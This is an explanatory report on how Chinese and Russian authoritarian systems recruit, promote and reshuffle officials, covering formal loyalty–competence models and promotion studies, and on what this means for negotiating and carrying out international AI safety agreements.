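# How authoritarian states recruit their officials, and what this means for AI safety cooperation

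## How authoritarian states choose officials, and what an AI agreement asks of them

An AI safety agreement is a commitment between states to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, for example by warning each other of accidents, ruling out certain uses or letting outsiders check how a developer trains its models. If China or Russia joined one, its officials would negotiate the text and carry it out at home. Political scientists have long studied how authoritarian governments choose their officials, mostly to explain economic growth or why regimes survive. Their work also bears on who would negotiate an AI agreement, what those people would know about the technology, and whether they could carry out what they signed.

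Rulers everywhere like to appoint people who share their politics. *Public administration in authoritarian regimes*, a set of ten propositions for comparative research, argues that this preference is stronger and less constrained in autocracies. Autocrats have no institutional protection against a coup, so they have reason to fear capable subordinates. This fear is the basis of the loyalty–competence trade-off, the claim that a ruler who appoints more capable people must accept a higher risk of betrayal. Loyalty is also harder to judge in autocracies because everyone has a reason to fake it.

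China and Russia both inherited their way of filling official posts from the Soviet nomenklatura. The word means the list of posts that a ruling communist party fills or approves, and by extension the people who hold them. A cadre is an official whose career the party's personnel organs manage. In the Soviet Union, the Communist Party and the KGB, the security service, oversaw appointments together. China's communists adopted the system and still run it. In Russia the party lost power in 1991, but many of its people and practices remained. Proekt, a Russian investigative outlet, calculated that 58% of those who rule Russia today either helped to rule the Soviet Union 35 years ago or descend from people who did. *How Putin Rules Russia's Nomenklatura* (Burkhardt, Guseva and colleagues, 2025) warns against making too much of the dynasties and argues that the method of recruiting and replacing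 officials is a more basic inheritance. The president's staff and the FSB, the KGB's main domestic successor, now do the screening.

### China: "the party manages cadres"

In China the party outranks the government at every level. A province has a governor, who heads its government, and a party secretary, who is senior to the governor. Lawrence (2021), writing for the US Congress, explained that the party also runs groups or committees inside other institutions and requires those institutions to report to higher party bodies.

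China's Party Congress, with more than two thousand delegates, meets every five years and approves a Central Committee, which in 2022 had 205 full members and 171 alternates. The Politburo, which began that term with 24 members, ranks above the Central Committee, and above it are its seven-member Standing Committee and the general secretary, Xi Jinping. The voting is ceremonial because the leaders have settled the names beforehand, according to Asia Society's *Understanding the Black Box of Chinese Politics*. Xi has moved decisions from the State Council, China's cabinet, to party commissions, dozens of which he created and chairs. A minister sent to AI talks may therefore have less say than a party official who stays in Beijing.

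The Central Organisation Department handles the personnel work. Gore (2015), in *The Central Organisation Department of the Chinese Communist Party*, put the number of officials it manages at 5,000, all of provincial or ministerial rank, in government, business firms and non-profit bodies. The department compiles confidential reports on them, checks their loyalty and rotates the promising ones through different regions and kinds of work. This rotation is probably better at producing administrators than specialists. But the department also considers the mix of expertise when it assembles whole leadership teams, so a ministry may have knowledge that its minister lacks. More powerful leaders have overruled the department's recommendations and ignored its investigations.

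Outsiders seldom see any of this happen, but Wen-Hsuan Tsai and fellow researchers did fieldwork in a county in central China between 2018 and 2020. *Reshaping the State* (Tsai 2026) describes how the county's organisation department fills a vacancy. The department secretly draws up two or three names from its personnel files. If the party secretary agrees to the list, a team of five senior officials chooses one of them. Inspectors then visit the nominee's workplace, where 30 to 50 colleagues give their opinion on unsigned forms. Before 2012 much of this was a formality, and one county leader recommended a personal driver for a leadership post. Under Xi, whoever recommends a cadre is held responsible for that cadre's performance, and the department keeps minutes so that superiors can later work out whom to punish.

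Tsai concludes that the department now warns against unfit candidates, though it cannot veto them. This account may be too favorable, since the head of the department was a university friend of one of the researchers and gave them access. It also concerns local posts, far below anyone who would negotiate about AI.

The evidence that merit drives promotion is weaker at higher levels. In *Meritocracy or Patronage?*, Su and Tao studied the promotion of China's provincial leaders since Mao's death. They compared each leader's prospects before and after a change of top leader, when some gained a former colleague as patron and others lost one, but their own abilities stayed the same. Having worked closely with the top leader gave them a large and lasting advantage. Su and Tao found no sign that individual merit, usually measured by economic growth, played a significant part. Other scholars have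 found that merit matters, or that merit and patronage both do, and Su and Tao attribute part of the disagreement to data errors in earlier work. Economic growth is also a poor guide to whether a leader could follow a technical argument about AI.

### Russia: the president's staff, the FSB and old acquaintances

In Russia, the president appoints federal ministers, and his staff, the Presidential Administration, manages personnel below them with the FSB. No ruling party has comparable control over appointments. The Presidential Administration and the FSB overlap, and Proekt reports that every chief personnel officer in the Kremlin since the late 1990s has come from the security services. Carnegie Endowment (2018) reported that the job had passed to Anatoly Seryshev, a former FSB official about whose career little was public.

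Appointments below the rank of minister look surprisingly orderly. Burkhardt and colleagues collected the biographies of about 700 deputy ministers and deputy heads of federal agencies who served between May 2018 and May 2024, roughly the rank that would draft and staff an agreement. In most years, 70 to 80% of new appointees came from another job in the federal executive, often one rank down in the same ministry. About 80% had a civilian background. Virtually all had a degree, though fewer than 5% had one from a Western university. The invasion of Ukraine hardly changed the pattern.

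Personal ties count for more at the top. *Russian Patronal Politics Beyond Putin* uses the term patronalism for politics in which people act together mainly through personal connections, and rewards and punishments fall on individuals. Under Putin, Russia's personal networks have lined up behind a single patron. In 2024, one of his former bodyguards became head of the customs service, and the husband of one of his relatives became energy minister. Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that Putin also leaves old acquaintances in the same posts for years, or creates new positions for them with vaguely defined authority. A job title in such a system is therefore weak evidence of what its holder can decide.

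Competence probably varies by ministry too. Russia Matters' *Bureaucracy as the Pillar of Stability* describes experienced professionals in the finance and economic ministries, where officials have to produce results. It contrasts them with the top siloviki, officials whose careers began in the military, police or security services, among whom loyalty is rewarded more than competence. This is an analyst's judgement that no one has measured, but if it is right, Russian delegations from an economic ministry and from the security bloc would bring very different knowledge to the same talks.

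Both countries make heavy use of what can be called a securitised career path, meaning a route to high office through the armed forces, security services or defence industry, or one in which secrecy and vetting govern promotion. The definition includes secrecy and vetting because the security services also help to screen civilians, and a count of former officers would leave out four in five of the Russian deputies. In Tsai's county, nominations were secret even for posts that had nothing to do with security.

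### Selection, incentives and compartmentalisation

Suppose an AI system causes a serious accident in one of these countries and the responsible official tells no one abroad. The official may not have understood what had happened, may have understood but been afraid to speak, or may not have been told. These three cases have different causes and call for different remedies, but they look identical from outside, and writers on authoritarian government often fail to distinguish them.

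If a state passes over people with technical knowledge when it chooses officials, friendlier relations will not give those officials the knowledge they lack. Foreign counterparts would do better to ask for outside experts to join the talks.

Incentives govern what officials do in office and keep them there. Russia uses both rewards and punishments. Of the deputies who lose their posts, 20 to 30% move to well-paid jobs at state companies, and another 10 to 20% take senior jobs in private business. The security services have made it known that anyone who resigns unasked will struggle to find work again. Prosecutors opened slightly more than two criminal cases a year against officials of this rank from 2018 to 2023, and in 2024 the authorities arrested ten such officials. A remedy for these incentives would have to change what happens to officials who speak up, and more technical training would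 achieve little.

Compartmentalisation limits what officials may know and whom they may discuss it with. Since the invasion of Ukraine, senior Russian officials have had to hand over their passports and get the Kremlin's approval to travel, and the FSB has routinely questioned others on their return. A capable engineer in a ministry with these rules has good reason to avoid foreign colleagues. Democracies also compartmentalise, through classification and security clearances, so secrecy alone does not show that the way authoritarian states choose officials is at fault.

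Officials can fear two kinds of risk. Career risk is the danger a decision poses to an official's own post, freedom or life. Strategic risk is the danger it poses to the state or the world, such as a war or an AI accident. An official can lower one by raising the other. In October 2022, shortly after explosions damaged the Crimean Bridge, the Kremlin dismissed a deputy transport minister, Aleksandr Sukhanov, and handed supervision of the bridge to the FSB. An official who saw this could conclude that after a disaster on his watch, he might lose his job and his ministry might lose its powers. He could then protect himself by concealing a small failure, which would endanger everyone else.

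Career risk is just as clear in China. The committee of 2022 had 376 members, but the Communist Party of China's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) gives an attendance of 162 full and 117 alternate members, or 279 in all, in October 2026. Not every absence was a purge, but the party confirmed that it had expelled 33 senior figures. Kommersant's *На пленуме ЦК КПК из партии исключили 33 высокопоставленных чиновника* (2026) lists a former industry minister, Jin Zhuanglong, and a former senior diplomat, Liu Jianchao, among them. China might well draw negotiators on technology from posts like these. Supporters of the campaign call it clean government, while analysts cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says ‘eliminated dangers’ after 33 expelled* (2026) think it clears the way for Xi to extend his rule. Either way, a foreign government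 faces much the same problem, because the person who made a promise may be gone before it falls due.

### Five tasks

An AI agreement would ask officials to do five things, and they draw on quite different qualities.

- They must understand the risks of frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. That means knowing enough to tell an alarming test result from a harmless one, or at least knowing whose judgement to trust.
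- They must bargain. A negotiator needs a mandate with some room in it, and needs to be able to explore a foreign proposal without looking disloyal at home.
- They must bind other agencies, including the army, the security services and the companies that build the models.
- They must report incidents honestly, through an incident notification channel, an agreed line by which one government warns another of a serious AI incident.
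- They must admit checks. Verification means checking that a party keeps an agreement by means that do not rest on its word, and some forms of it would bring foreigners close to secret facilities. The services that guard those secrets may also be the ones that vet the official's career.

Binding other agencies is harder than one might expect in a command system. Burns, in an early description of the Chinese nomenklatura, pointed out that central ministers hold the same rank as provincial governors, so rank alone would not let a minister order a governor to open a data centre to inspectors. *Public administration in authoritarian regimes* proposes that rulers may keep their agencies divided on purpose, so that nobody below them can coordinate anything ambitious. If so, an agreement would hold while the leader took an interest in it but could weaken quickly once he stopped.

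Choosing officials for loyalty can help an agreement as well as harm it. A confidant of the leader might be unable to judge an AI model but still do more than any engineer to make the army comply. The general claim that authoritarian officials are "worse" partners is therefore too crude to test. Researchers can instead examine the separate effects of selection on officials' expertise, their attitudes to risk, and their authority to deliver.

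Officials' private views are rarely observable, so most of the evidence on these links is indirect. Chinese politicians hide their factional ties, and observers guess at them from birthplaces, schools and overlapping jobs. Even the people involved in a promotion often cannot tell what decided it, the Asia Society notes. Appointments among the Russian siloviki happen almost entirely out of sight, according to Re: Russia (2023). Officials' public actions reveal little about their views. Russia.Post describes a drone unit in which members of the Russian elite can serve for three or six months, 50 to 70 kilometres from the front, and come home with proof of their patriotism. Serving there shows that a man knows what the Kremlin wants to see, but not what he thinks of the war. Researchers therefore rely on career records, surveys of more accessible officials and the archives of past negotiations.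 Even with these sources, they often cannot tell an official who believes the leader's line from one who repeats it to stay in office.

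## Models of the choice between loyalty and competence, and tests on ministers

The loyalty–competence trade-off sounds plausible but needs an argument, because capable people are not obviously less loyal than others, and their better work ought to help a ruler stay in power. Economists and political scientists have therefore built formal models of when ability would lead to betrayal. Most of these models are mathematical games, which specify the players, what each knows and what each stands to gain. The modellers then work out what happens if all the players pursue their own interests.

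### An adviser who can see the ruler's weakness

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin published the best-known model in 2011 under the title *Dictators and Their Viziers*. It has three players: a dictator, a vizier (his chief adviser) and an enemy who wants to replace the dictator. In outline, the game runs like this:

1. The dictator chooses a vizier and knows how competent each candidate is.
2. An enemy appears, who may be strong or weak. The vizier receives some information about which he is, and a more competent vizier receives more accurate information.
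3. The vizier either stays loyal or sides with the enemy.
4. If he has sided with a strong enemy, the dictator falls and the vizier shares in the gains. If the enemy turns out to be weak, the dictator survives and can punish him.

Competence here means only skill at judging how dangerous the dictator's enemies are. A competent vizier can tell a serious plot from a harmless one, which makes him both useful and a threat to the dictator. One of the model's creators explained in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013) that competent people tend to notice when the leader is weak and change sides.

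The following example is much simpler than the published model and uses invented numbers. Suppose a challenger has a 0.3 probability of being strong and can win only with the adviser's help. An able adviser judges the challenger's strength correctly 90% of the time, and a weaker adviser 60% of the time. An adviser who betrays the ruler gets 1 if the challenger is strong and 0 if he is weak. An adviser who stays loyal gets 0.5 either way. An adviser will therefore change sides once he thinks the challenger is more likely than not to be strong.

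Suppose that the able adviser's information points to a strong challenger. Either the challenger is strong and the adviser has read him correctly (0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27), or the challenger is weak and the adviser is mistaken (0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07). The chance that the challenger is strong is therefore 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79, so the able adviser betrays the ruler. The weaker adviser knows that he is wrong more often. For him, the same warning puts the chance at 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28), or about 0.39, so he stays with the ruler.

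| Adviser | Challenger appears | Estimated chance that he is strong | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able | Strong | 0.79 | Betray |
| Able | Weak | 0.05 | Stay |
| Weaker | Strong | 0.39 | Stay |
| Weaker | Weak | 0.22 | Stay |

The weaker adviser is loyal because nothing he could learn would change his mind.

To keep the able adviser, the ruler would have to raise the reward for loyalty from 0.5 to just over 0.79. Since he cannot tell what the adviser has seen, he would always have to pay this, even in the 66% of cases when the challenger looks weak and the adviser would have stayed anyway. The weaker adviser would stay for anything above 0.39. A ruler who wants to be safe would therefore have to pay the abler adviser 0.40 more, and should hire him only if his work is worth at least that much more.

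The ruler could replace some of the pay with threats. If the penalty for a failed betrayal were more than about 1.43, instead of zero, even the able adviser would stay for 0.5. But a ruler can carry out a threat only if he survives, and an adviser has to trust him to keep paying after the danger has passed.

The result also depends on how secure the ruler is. If the chance of a strong challenger is below 0.1, the able adviser never betrays, so the ruler can have ability without extra risk. If it is above 0.6, the weaker adviser betrays whatever he sees, and the able one is slightly safer because he sometimes mistakes a strong challenger for a weak one. In this simple example, then, the trade-off between loyalty and competence holds only for rulers in moderate danger, and applying it to Xi or Putin would require knowing how secure each of them feels.

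The Moscow Times article calls the 2011 model a "toy model", like the models of the atom in school physics, which give a rough idea of how something works but are no good for precise forecasts. Egorov and Sonin (2026) are similarly cautious in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, writing that a game between a dictator and a subordinate represents a dictatorship about as well as a game between an employer and an employee represents a firm. They also point out that the model deals with coups, which come from inside the regime, whereas other models deal with protests and revolutions. They cite an estimate that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002.

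For AI policy, the most important limitation of the 2011 model is probably that it defines competence as the ability to predict who will win a power struggle. Someone can be excellent at evaluating AI models but hopeless at this, and a ruler in the 2011 model would have no reason to fear such a person.

### What officials can fall back on

An official may also be disloyal because he would do well enough without the ruler. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) models this as a repeated game. In each period the ruler hires a subordinate who is either competent or incompetent at some task, such as running the economy. The subordinate decides how loyal to be, and more loyalty gives the ruler a better chance of surviving. If the ruler falls, his successor may hire people who are out of work.

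Zakharov shows that less competent subordinates will be more loyal. The intuition is that a new ruler has more use for a good economist than for a bad one, so the good economist has less to fear from a change of ruler. As an invented example, suppose the job is worth 1 and a new ruler would rehire 60% of competent officials but only 10% of the others. If the old ruler falls, a competent official can then expect to lose 0.4 and an incompetent one 0.9. Suppose also that either could raise the ruler's chance of survival by 50 percentage points, through effort equivalent to losing 0.3. The expected benefit would be 0.2 for the competent official and 0.45 for the incompetent one, so only the incompetent one would make the effort.

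It follows that rulers who care about economic performance will hire more competent people and lose power sooner, and that rulers who last a long time will not have better economies. Zakharov also finds that rulers hire incompetent people more often when they care more about the future, although one might expect a patient ruler to invest in good officials.

*Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* applies similar reasoning to armies. It argues that a serious threat from outside the regime leads rulers to choose competent commanders only in narrow circumstances. On an older view, rulers facing such a threat choose competence because they need protection more than they fear a coup. But a competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so its officers have little reason to save the ruler from a popular uprising, and will do so only if the rebels are radical enough to threaten the whole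 elite. If this is right, a foreign threat or a technological race with the United States may do less to bring capable people into sensitive posts than one would hope.

Democratic politicians face a version of the same problem. *La Cordata* (Dessein and Garicano, 2025) models contests between political teams. Talented members of a campaign have other offers and may leave when the polls turn bad, so a leader has reason to prefer loyalists with nowhere else to go. Loyalty becomes more valuable as talented people's other offers improve and as elections become more competitive, and paying people more does not remove the problem. A preference for loyalists is therefore not a sign of dictatorship. The penalty for choosing badly does differ, since a democratic leader whose team deserts him usually loses only an election.

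### Experts without a power base

If rulers fear competent subordinates because such people can survive on their own or help a rival, a ruler might look for skilled people who have no political allies. In a University of Chicago master's thesis, *Loyalty-Competence Tradeoff 2.0*, Liu (2024) calls such officials "weak experts" and argues that Xi Jinping has favoured them.

Liu assembled biographies of China's provincial leaders from 2013 to 2022, and counted experts as weak if they did not belong to the factions of Xi's predecessors, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao. In regressions, including some that allow for fixed differences between the units compared, these weak experts were associated with more high-technology patents and more efficient use of government funds. They also praised Xi's ideological campaign more often, which Liu takes as a sign of loyalty.

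The idea is more convincing than the evidence for it. An official without a patron might praise the leader only because he feels exposed. The patents are a better measure, but Xi may have sent technically trained officials to provinces where he already expected technology to grow. An official without ties to former leaders may also still have ties to Xi. Su and Tao found that having worked with the top leader was a large advantage in Chinese promotions, and some of Liu's weak experts may have had Xi as their patron.

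A weak expert may also become powerful, because success brings resources, followers and a reputation. Liu's review of the literature describes how Soviet leaders employed technical specialists to industrialise the country, then removed them once the most urgent problems were over. One historian Liu cites interprets the "Industrial Party" trial of 1930 as an attack on engineers who had gained influence and whose expert advice threatened Stalin's authority. Experts who know this history might therefore prefer to remain obscure.

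### Do autocrats promote educated ministers?

The models disagree about what kind of competence a ruler should fear, and data on ministers can help settle the question. In *Testing the "China Model" of Meritocratic Promotions*, Lee and Schuler (2019) separate technical competence, the ability to find the right policy, from political competence, the ability to win support. They expected autocrats to welcome technical competence but to fear political competence, at least in ministers powerful enough to become rivals.

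Lee and Schuler followed 994 ministers in nine East Asian countries from 2005 to 2016. They classed China, Vietnam, Malaysia and Singapore as autocracies, and Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Indonesia and the Philippines as democracies. They measured technical competence by a minister's highest degree, and political competence by public prominence, meaning how often people searched for the minister's name on Google or, in China, on Baidu. They then estimated how each characteristic changed the rate at which ministers moved up to more powerful posts.

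In the autocracies, each further degree, such as a doctorate instead of a master's, multiplied the rate of promotion by about 2.9. In the democracies education made no detectable difference. Prominence helped democratic ministers at every level. It also helped autocratic ministers in less powerful ministries, but in the most powerful ones, such as defence, finance and foreign affairs, it did the opposite. There, each additional point of search interest reduced the rate of promotion by 32%. (A point is one hundredth of the peak interest in the country's most-searched politician.)

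This is evidence against the simple claim that dictators shun ability, but not very strong evidence. The autocratic sample in the main analysis has only 141 ministers and 41 promotions, about 14 of them from the most powerful ministries. The standard error on the figure of 2.9 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.0 to 8.1, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. When Lee and Schuler allowed the effect of prominence to vary between ministries, the estimate for education fell to about 2.4 and was significant only at the 10% level. They also observed only people who had already become ministers, and a ruler may have kept out the candidates he feared most earlier. All four autocracies had strong ruling parties, and Lee and Schuler warn that their result on education may not extend to other kinds of regime, which would include Russia.

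A degree is also a poor guide to whether a minister knows anything about the ministry's work. Lee and Schuler found that ministers' field of education matched their job in 62% of cases in South Korea and 64% in Taiwan. The share was between 37% and 49% in China, Vietnam, Indonesia and the Philippines, and only about 20 to 25% in Japan, Malaysia and Singapore. Parliamentary government, under which prime ministers tend to appoint fellow politicians, seems to explain more of this variation than dictatorship does. A Chinese minister who had never studied the subject of an AI negotiation would not be unusual, and the same could easily be true of a Japanese minister.

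Some rulers avoid choosing between loyalty and competence by giving loyal and competent ministers different jobs. In *Loyalty or competence?*, El Haddad studied the careers of Moroccan cabinet members between 1956 and 2016. Politically competent ministers, such as party leaders, received technical ministries, while ministers loyal to the monarchy received posts that cut across the whole government, from which they could monitor the others. El Haddad argues that this makes the trade-off less severe for monarchies.

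The arrangement worked only in quiet times. When the regime came under internal or external pressure, the party leaders gained ground over ministers with ties to the royal family. If danger always made rulers turn to loyalists, the opposite would have happened. Perhaps a threatened king needs to bring outsiders in before they join his opponents. The Moroccan case may not extend to China and Russia, because a king has a recognised heir and neither Xi nor Putin does. But pairing a specialist with someone who watches him does not require a king, so foreign negotiators may well meet the practice elsewhere.

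### Moving people instead of dismissing them

After appointing an official, a ruler can still move or dismiss him if he comes to distrust him. Baturo and Olar (2026), in *Reshuffles or Dismissals?*, collected data on autocratic cabinets between 1967 and 2020, and on the politburos of communist parties. In the median case, a ruler dismissed about one in seven of his top officials each year and moved a similar share to different posts.

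Rulers who relied on reshuffles kept power for longer, while those who relied on dismissals were more likely to lose it. Baturo and Olar argue that both methods stop officials from building a power base and plotting together. But when a ruler dismisses an official, the others learn that they could be next. After a reshuffle, officials can expect to keep a place in the regime even if they lose their present job, so they still have a stake in its survival.

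Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus is their main example. Eight men led his security service, the KGB, between 1994 and 2020. Two later became secretary of the Security Council, two became ambassadors, two took over important state companies, one became defence minister, and only one retired. When mass protests broke out in 2020, Lukashenko moved the officials who had failed to foresee them to other jobs, and hardly anyone in the elite deserted him. Putin did much the same in 2024, when he made his defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, secretary of the Security Council.

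The reshuffles may not have caused the rulers to survive, since a ruler who feels safe can be gentle, while one who fears a plot may have to dismiss people. The pattern remained when Baturo and Olar controlled for failed coups, the strength of the leader and the cohesion of the elite, but they acknowledge that observational data cannot settle the question.

Studies of Africa suggest that a minister's risk of losing office also depends on how long he has served and on the type of regime. *The Dictator's Inner Circle* uses data on cabinet ministers in sub-Saharan Africa since independence, and finds that this risk rises at first and then falls once a minister is entrenched. In its theory, a subordinate's capacity to stage a coup grows with time in office, but so does the value of the position he would be risking. *Dominant Party Rule, Elections, and Cabinet Instability in African Autocracies*,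 which covers 94 leaders in 37 countries between 1976 and 2010, argues that personalist leaders can reshuffle their cabinets more arbitrarily than leaders who depend on a dominant party.

The turnover rates that Baturo and Olar report would matter a great deal to a long-running agreement. If one official in seven were dismissed each year and another one in seven moved to a different post, and everyone faced the same risks, only about 36% would be in the same post after three years, and about 63% would still be somewhere in the leadership. This is a rough calculation, since the risks clearly differ between people and countries. It suggests that a foreign government would often lose its counterpart to another job in the same regime, where he could still be of some help if he dared to stay in touch.

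### Where the trade-off fails

Some rulers hire very able people and keep them. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* informally describes a newer model he developed with Luo and Pantoja. In it, the danger comes from the ruler's right-hand man himself, who may try to take the ruler's place, and the ruler can choose not to have one. An incompetent ruler may choose this because he could not count on winning a contest for power. Gehlbach's example is Idi Amin of Uganda. Most rulers choose someone of middling ability, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. A highly competent ruler can risk a highly competent deputy, as Kemal Atatürk did in Turkey with İsmet İnönü, but Gehlbach regards such partnerships as exceptional.

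The same political system can therefore give quite different results under different rulers. *Career Concerns Beijing Style* (2021) suggests that it can do so even when the rulers are alike. China's leaders are as unconstrained as other autocrats once they reach the top, so it is puzzling that they should keep a promise to promote people on merit when others do not. The paper's explanation is that promotion on merit and its absence can each sustain themselves, because officials work for promotion if they expect good work to bring it and otherwise do not bother. Since the theory is consistent with both outcomes, it cannot be used to determine which one China is in.

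Studies also disagree about how patience affects an autocrat's choice of officials. Lee and Schuler expect autocrats to value technical skill because they can wait longer than elected politicians for its benefits. In Zakharov's model, a patient ruler is more inclined to hire incompetent officials because he has more future years in power to protect. Both arguments may be correct if they concern different officials. A patient ruler could want an excellent engineer to run the power grid and a loyal but mediocre commander to run the palace guard. Neither study tests this directly, and researchers could easily use the distinction to explain away any result.

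Successions are another difficult case, because a new ruler needs capable administrators but the people already in office owe their careers to someone else. *The Double Bind of Successors* examined 173 regional heads appointed in Kazakhstan between 2013 and 2024, before and after Kassym-Jomart Tokayev took over from Nursultan Nazarbayev. At first, Tokayev appointed more people with experience in central government. After the unrest of January 2022, he relied much less on senior figures from the Nazarbayev era and appointed younger officials, but he kept choosing people with central experience. The unrest evidently made him care more about officials' loyalties, but he still valued competence.

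This evidence suggests that the trade-off between loyalty and competence is narrower than it sounds. Rulers have reason to fear subordinates who could replace them or do well under a successor, and technical skill matters only to the extent that it helps someone do either.

### What this implies for AI posts

None of these studies looked at officials who handle AI, so their implications for such posts are a matter of inference.

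People who understand frontier models can often earn more in industry or abroad than in government. In Zakharov's model, an official's alternative to serving the present ruler is serving the next one. A private job should weaken loyalty in the same way if it would survive the ruler's fall. A job at a domestic company that depends on state contracts might not survive it, but a job at a foreign laboratory would. A ruler therefore has most reason to distrust the experts with the best foreign job prospects, who are also the most useful in talks with foreigners.

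The ruler could pay competent officials more to keep them loyal, but it is cheaper to reduce their chances of finding other work. In the second numerical example, a competent official whose chance of finding other work fell from 60% to 10% would become as loyal as an incompetent one. Russia's controls on its officials' passports and travel may have this effect, whatever their purpose. They also make it harder for Russian experts to get to know foreign ones. Some of the best candidates will presumably refuse a government post on these terms. The models mostly leave this out because they let the ruler choose from everyone.

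The models also suggest that an expertise–authority gap is likely, in which powerful officials cannot evaluate AI models and the people who can are in posts with little power. A ruler has little to fear from someone who tests AI models at a standards institute. Lee and Schuler class science and technology among the least powerful ministries, where prominence seemed to help a minister's career. An official in charge of AI for surveillance or the armed forces could do far more to help or hinder a coup, so a ruler would want a loyalist there.

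Foreign governments could respond by asking for two people, an expert and someone the leader trusts. This would resemble the Moroccan arrangement and have the same drawback, that the expert would have to speak in front of the person assigned to watch him. Because officials change jobs often, it would also make sense to assign duties, such as answering an incident line, to a post instead of a person.

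Accidents could be the hardest case. In the first example, news of a serious AI accident might make the ruler look weaker and raise the chance of a strong challenger from 0.3 to 0.45. The weaker adviser, on seeing signs of a strong challenger, would then put the chance at 0.55 and change sides. A ruler who understood this would want to keep the news from his own officials, including those meant to pass it on to other countries. The argument applies only to accidents bad enough to shake confidence in the ruler. Smaller failures would be safer to report, so an incident notification channel might do better to start with those.

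## Career records of China's leaders: engineers, defence managers and purges

The Communist Party of China publishes short biographies of its senior officials, with their birthplaces, degrees and past jobs. Scholars use them to estimate what gets an official promoted and to count how many leaders have a technical background. This work helps show how much technical knowledge China's leaders bring to an AI agreement and how long they are likely to stay in their posts.

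### What promotion studies can separate

The promotion studies mostly use regression, which estimates how an official's chances of promotion change with one factor, such as local economic growth, when the other measured factors stay the same. Regression can separate the effects of two factors only if the data contain good measures of both.

*Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (Shih, Adolph and Liu, 2012) estimated the party rank of members of the Central Committees chosen between 1982 and 2002. Factional ties to top leaders, education and the revenue collected by an official's province all predicted higher rank. Economic growth made no detectable difference. This counts against the view that the party rewards good economic management, but the study covers only people who had already reached the Central Committee, and growth may have helped them get that far. It is also unclear why factional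 ties help. A leader may promote former colleagues because he trusts them, or because he has seen that they are good at their jobs.

Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2015), in *Political Selection in China*, allowed connections and growth to work together. In simplified form, their regression for provincial leaders looks like this:

chance of promotion = a × growth + b × connection + c × (growth × connection) + other factors

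Connection is 1 for a provincial leader who once worked with a member of the top leadership, and 0 for any other. An extra point of growth adds a to an unconnected leader's promotion prospects and a + c to a connected leader's. The study found that c was positive, so growth helped connected leaders more. Its explanation is that a connection makes a capable subordinate safe to promote. If so, a ruler can avoid the trade-off between loyalty and competence, but only when promoting people he already knows.

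The regression cannot easily rule out a less flattering explanation, that patrons first steer investment to the provinces of officials they plan to promote, and so cause both the growth and the promotions.

*Does Performance Matter?* (Landry, Lü and Duan 2018) compared provinces, cities and counties, and found that economic growth mattered more for promotion at the lower levels. This fits the theory well. A county leader is no threat to anyone in Beijing, so his superiors can safely reward results. But China has 31 provincial party secretaries and well over two thousand counties, so an effect of the same size would be much easier to detect among county leaders.

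All three studies use data from before Xi Jinping took power in 2012, and none of them measures officials' technical knowledge. Evidence of that knowledge has to come from what the leaders studied and where they worked.

### How many technocrats?

A technocrat is broadly an official with scientific or engineering training and work experience, but definitions vary. Cheng Li's definition in *Chinese Technocrats 2.0* (2022) requires a specialised education in engineering or natural science, a professional job such as engineer, and a leadership position. It excludes economists, and also leaders who took an engineering degree but never practised, including Xi, who studied chemical engineering.

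On this definition, technocrats made up 2% of the Central Committee's full members in 1982, more than half in 1997, and 17.6% in 2017. In the Politburo they fell from 18 of 24 members in 2002 to 2 of 25 in 2017. Cheng Li attributes much of the decline to Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, whose protégés rose through the Communist Youth League and had more often studied law, economic management or party affairs. Xi's preference for engineers, which many writers treat as a fixed trait, became visible at this level only after his first five years, during which the share kept falling.

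The number of technocrats recovered at the party congress of October 2022. MacroPolo, a think tank that specialised in China's economy and politics, counted 69 among the 205 full members of the new Central Committee, or 34%, and 8 among the 24 members of the Politburo. Cheng Li had forecast 32.5% for the Central Committee a month earlier. But in *China's new scientists*, a paper for the British institute Chatham House, Yu (2023) counted only five scientists in the Politburo. Three other sources counted four, five and six members with technical or military-industrial backgrounds, and they did not all count the same people.

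| Politburo member | Background | Yu | Asia Society | Ding and Tang | South China Morning Post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma Xingrui | Spacecraft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yuan Jiajun | Spacecraft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang Guoqing | Arms industry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Li Ganjie | Nuclear safety | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chen Jining | Environmental engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |
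| Liu Guozhong | Artillery engineering | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yin Li | Public health | No | No | No | Yes |

Asia Society's *Aerospace Engineers to Communist Party Leaders* covered people from military industry, so it left out Chen, an environmental engineer, and included Liu, though it acknowledged that he is not typical. Ding and Tang (2024), in *Xi Jinping Has Further Boosted the Military-Industrial Group of China*, counted only people who had built a career in defence companies or in seven universities close to the armed forces, which excluded Li Ganjie, a nuclear regulator. The South China Morning Post's *China's Communist Party looks to science cadres* used the loosest test, qualifications in science or technology, and so included a public health expert.

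The table lists seven people. Ding Xuexiang, who spent 17 years at a materials research institute in Shanghai, also meets Cheng Li's definition, but the lists of newcomers omit him because he was already in the Politburo. Adding him brings the total to eight, the same as MacroPolo's. The counts may therefore differ only in whom they were meant to include, although MacroPolo could have reached eight with different people.

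A comparison of Cheng Li's figure with MacroPolo's suggests that the share of technocrats in the Central Committee roughly doubled between 2017 and 2022. The increase came mainly from engineers who had become managers, which matters more for AI policy than the increase itself. Over the same period, the number of members who also belonged to China's academies of sciences and engineering rose only from 25 to 29, according to the South China Morning Post. Even the officials Yu counts as "scientists" include Zhang Guoqing, who has a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and rose through an arms manufacturer, where he began as a project manager for the Middle East.

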